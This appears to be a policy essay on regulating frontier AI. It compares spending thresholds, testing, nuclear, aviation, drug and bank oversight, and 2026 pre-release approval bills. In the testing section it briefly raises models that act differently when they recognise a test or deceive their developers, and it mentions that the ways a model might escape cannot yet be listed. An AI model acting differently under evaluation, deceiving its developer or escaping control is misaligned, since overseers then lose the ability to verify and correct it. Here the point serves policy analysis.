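A spending test would miss a small company that finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model. Lindsey cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 3% of SB 1047's computing-power threshold. R1 still beat frontier models from a few months earlier on one test of general ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't reject rules for particular models, which a law could use to cover such cases.

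### Immature tests and fast-changing models

A privacy investigator can refuse a website's cookies and see whether the site sets them anyway. Nobody has a comparable test to show that a model won't deceive its developer. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute says more powerful models are harder to oversee because people understand less about why they act as they do.

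Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Volkswagen deliberately designed cars to do this. Their software detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on, while on the road some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The rule was precise, but the cars passed for years because the tests didn't capture their emissions on the road. An AI developer might not even know that its model was behaving differently during tests.

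This weakens the case for writing a particular test and passing score into a statute. It has less effect on the case for requiring developers to run tests, keep the results and let outsiders examine them. The Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private organizations to verify models because the tests the government would need don't exist yet. But verifiers that developers choose and pay would have the same conflict of interest as the privacy seal programs.

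Models also change faster than rules. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could once roughly predict a new model's abilities from the resources used to train it. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers when it had more time to think. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, a much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding.

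The US medical privacy rule began to bind hospitals seven years after Congress passed HIPAA, but it was still useful because hospitals still kept medical records. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the act's biggest problem. Legislators would do better to set broad duties and let an agency update the details. But the 1838 steamboat act shows that vague duties achieve little if nobody supplies the details.

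### Foreign rivals

AP reports that President Trump objects to anything that could hinder AI companies, partly because he considers them critical to global competition. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that countries face the same collective-action problem as companies, because a country that slows down alone does not slow its rivals. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that democracies can slow down only so far because they feel they must stay ahead of China.

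Opponents of early regulation often point to Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865. It required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag, and limited speeds to four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind, but the restrictions also applied to the lighter cars that came later, until a new act replaced them in 1896. Many commentators blame the restrictions for Britain's loss of its early lead in cars to France, Germany and the United States, a view Lindsey reports but doesn't try to prove.

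Foreign competition is a more serious objection in AI than in privacy. The EU can protect its residents' privacy from foreign websites by regulating companies that sell to Europeans, but a foreign AI model could break into a European hospital's computers even if nobody sold it in Europe. Small countries also have less leverage over developers than the EU, which has a larger market. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that developers might leave the UK rather than accept new requirements.

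However, this argument weakens the case for some duties much more than others. A country could lose its lead during a long pause, but filing an incident report would barely slow a developer, and security rules can protect the lead by preventing rivals from stealing model weights. If the leading American developer were six months ahead, a 30-day review before release would use up a sixth of that lead in public products, but the developer could continue its research during the review.

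An international agreement would deal with the problem more directly. But Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, argues that AI is harder to verify than earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. Inspectors can count missiles, but from outside, a data center training a dangerous model may look much like one running a chatbot. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto missile sites. So rivals can accept inspection, but AI inspectors would need to find out what a data center is running.

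### Nuclear licensing and capped liability

Companies in other dangerous industries need permission before they operate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews a reactor's design, site, operator training and emergency plans. The owner has to analyze specific accidents, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe, and show that the safety systems would keep the fuel from overheating. The NRC's guideline is less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

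Engineers can make these estimates because they understand the physics and have failure records for pumps and valves. AI researchers can't yet list all the ways a model might escape, let alone estimate how likely each one is.

Nuclear licensing is also very slow. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million on its first design and the application for it, and the NRC's technical review took over three years. An AI model would be obsolete by the end of such a review. The NRC's practice of stationing resident inspectors at plants is easier to copy, because inspection depends more on access than on a complete theory of what can go wrong.

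Congress also capped the nuclear industry's liability in 1957, because insurers wouldn't cover the largest accidents. The limit is now about $16 billion per accident, and Congress would have to decide how to deal with any damage above that. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about $190 billion, roughly twelve times as much. Reactor owners wouldn't pay the full cost of the worst possible accident, so the public relies on the NRC to make one unlikely. If Congress capped AI developers' liability without comparable supervision, developers would have one less reason to be careful.

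### Aircraft certification

An aircraft manufacturer needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for each new design. The certification tests include loading a wing to one and a half times the greatest force expected in service. The manufacturer must also show that any failure that could destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, which the FAA usually interprets as about once in a billion flight hours.

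Aircraft certification draws on decades of crash investigations and parts that fail at known rates. Frontier AI has neither, but it already shares one weakness of aircraft certification, which is that regulators depend on what companies know about their own products. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking because they know the aircraft best. Boeing didn't fully tell the agency how much power it had given a piece of flight-control software on the 737 MAX, and that software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. An AI regulator would depend even more on developers' knowledge.

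### Drug approval

Under the 1906 drug law, the government had to find a dangerous product already on sale and prove its case. Since 1938, manufacturers have had to provide evidence that a drug is safe before selling it, and since 1962 they have also had to show that it works. They need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) even to begin human trials, which start with small groups.

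Carpenter (2024) calls this kind of system approval regulation and gives several reasons why a simple version would fit frontier AI poorly. A drug is a fixed substance, while a model can do more when someone connects it to new software, so it is hard to say what the regulator has approved. Drug trials also count illnesses and deaths among the people who take the drug, but researchers testing a model may not know which harms to look for, and the victims may never have used it.

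Drug regulation does offer a useful model for approval in stages. A regulator could require a developer to get approval first for its sealed test environment, then for a small release, and finally for general use. This would control some of the danger before release without the regulator having to predict everything from one test.

### Bank supervision

A US bank needs a charter before it opens, and regulators examine its managers, business plan and capital. Each of the largest banks then has a team of federal examiners who work on it full time, often from its offices. The examiners look at whether the bank understands its risks and has enough capital to survive losses, but they don't approve every loan.

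Frontier AI has no measure as useful as a bank's capital, but an examiner could still find out whether a developer ran the tests it promised or ignored a warning from its staff. Bank supervision seems the easiest of the four systems to apply now.

Examiners also need someone willing to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. A later Federal Reserve review found that the supervisors hadn't acted forcefully enough.

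In October Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed federal charters for AI companies, modeled on those for national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and every charter would need renewal after ten years. Executives would certify their company's safety four times a year under penalty of perjury. But the proposal doesn't define "AI company", and Congress seems a poor choice to judge individual developers because it lacks both the expertise of examiners and their distance from politics.

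Another financial model is FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory body. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a similar body for AI, with rules that would bind every frontier developer. Companies couldn't avoid the rules by leaving, as they could with the privacy programs, but critics worry that the industry would capture the body.

### Approval before an AI release

The United States has already blocked AI models without a licensing law. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, stated that it didn't authorize mandatory licensing. On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a wider release in July. The Center for American Progress's *The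 Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* objects that the administration imposed these restrictions without public rules or explicit authority from Congress.

Members of both parties asked the Commerce Department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

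The bills now under discussion would give the government this power openly. The table also includes a draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes that draft.

| Proposal | Who checks the model | When | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Before internal use or release | The commerce secretary |
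| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Before release | The government, by refusing approval |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA) | Before release or after major changes | The government, if the developer doesn't follow NSA recommendations |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered outside evaluators | Regularly | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

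Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, accepts that the cybersecurity risks are real but thinks government approval is the wrong response. This objection has some force because the tests are immature, and an agency could delay a safe model and still approve a dangerous one. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines a separate legal risk, that judges would strike down an approval law under the First Amendment's protection of speech.

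The Cato Institute (2026) warns that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies the government dislikes. The Center for American Progress has the same fear about the current arrangement, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review. The Center's conclusion seems better supported, because the government blocked Anthropic's models even without a licensing law. Anthropic's draft would go further by leaving the decision to a judge. But the judge could act only on a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 defines as catastrophic, which would be hard to prove with immature tests.

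To prevent long delays, the American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and let the developer release it if the government missed the deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The 1938 drug law had a similar rule, which generally let a company sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly finding its application incomplete, which restarted the clock. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, and in 1962 Congress ended automatic approval. Under the AI bill, a dangerous model could reach the public because the NSA had too few people to review it in time.
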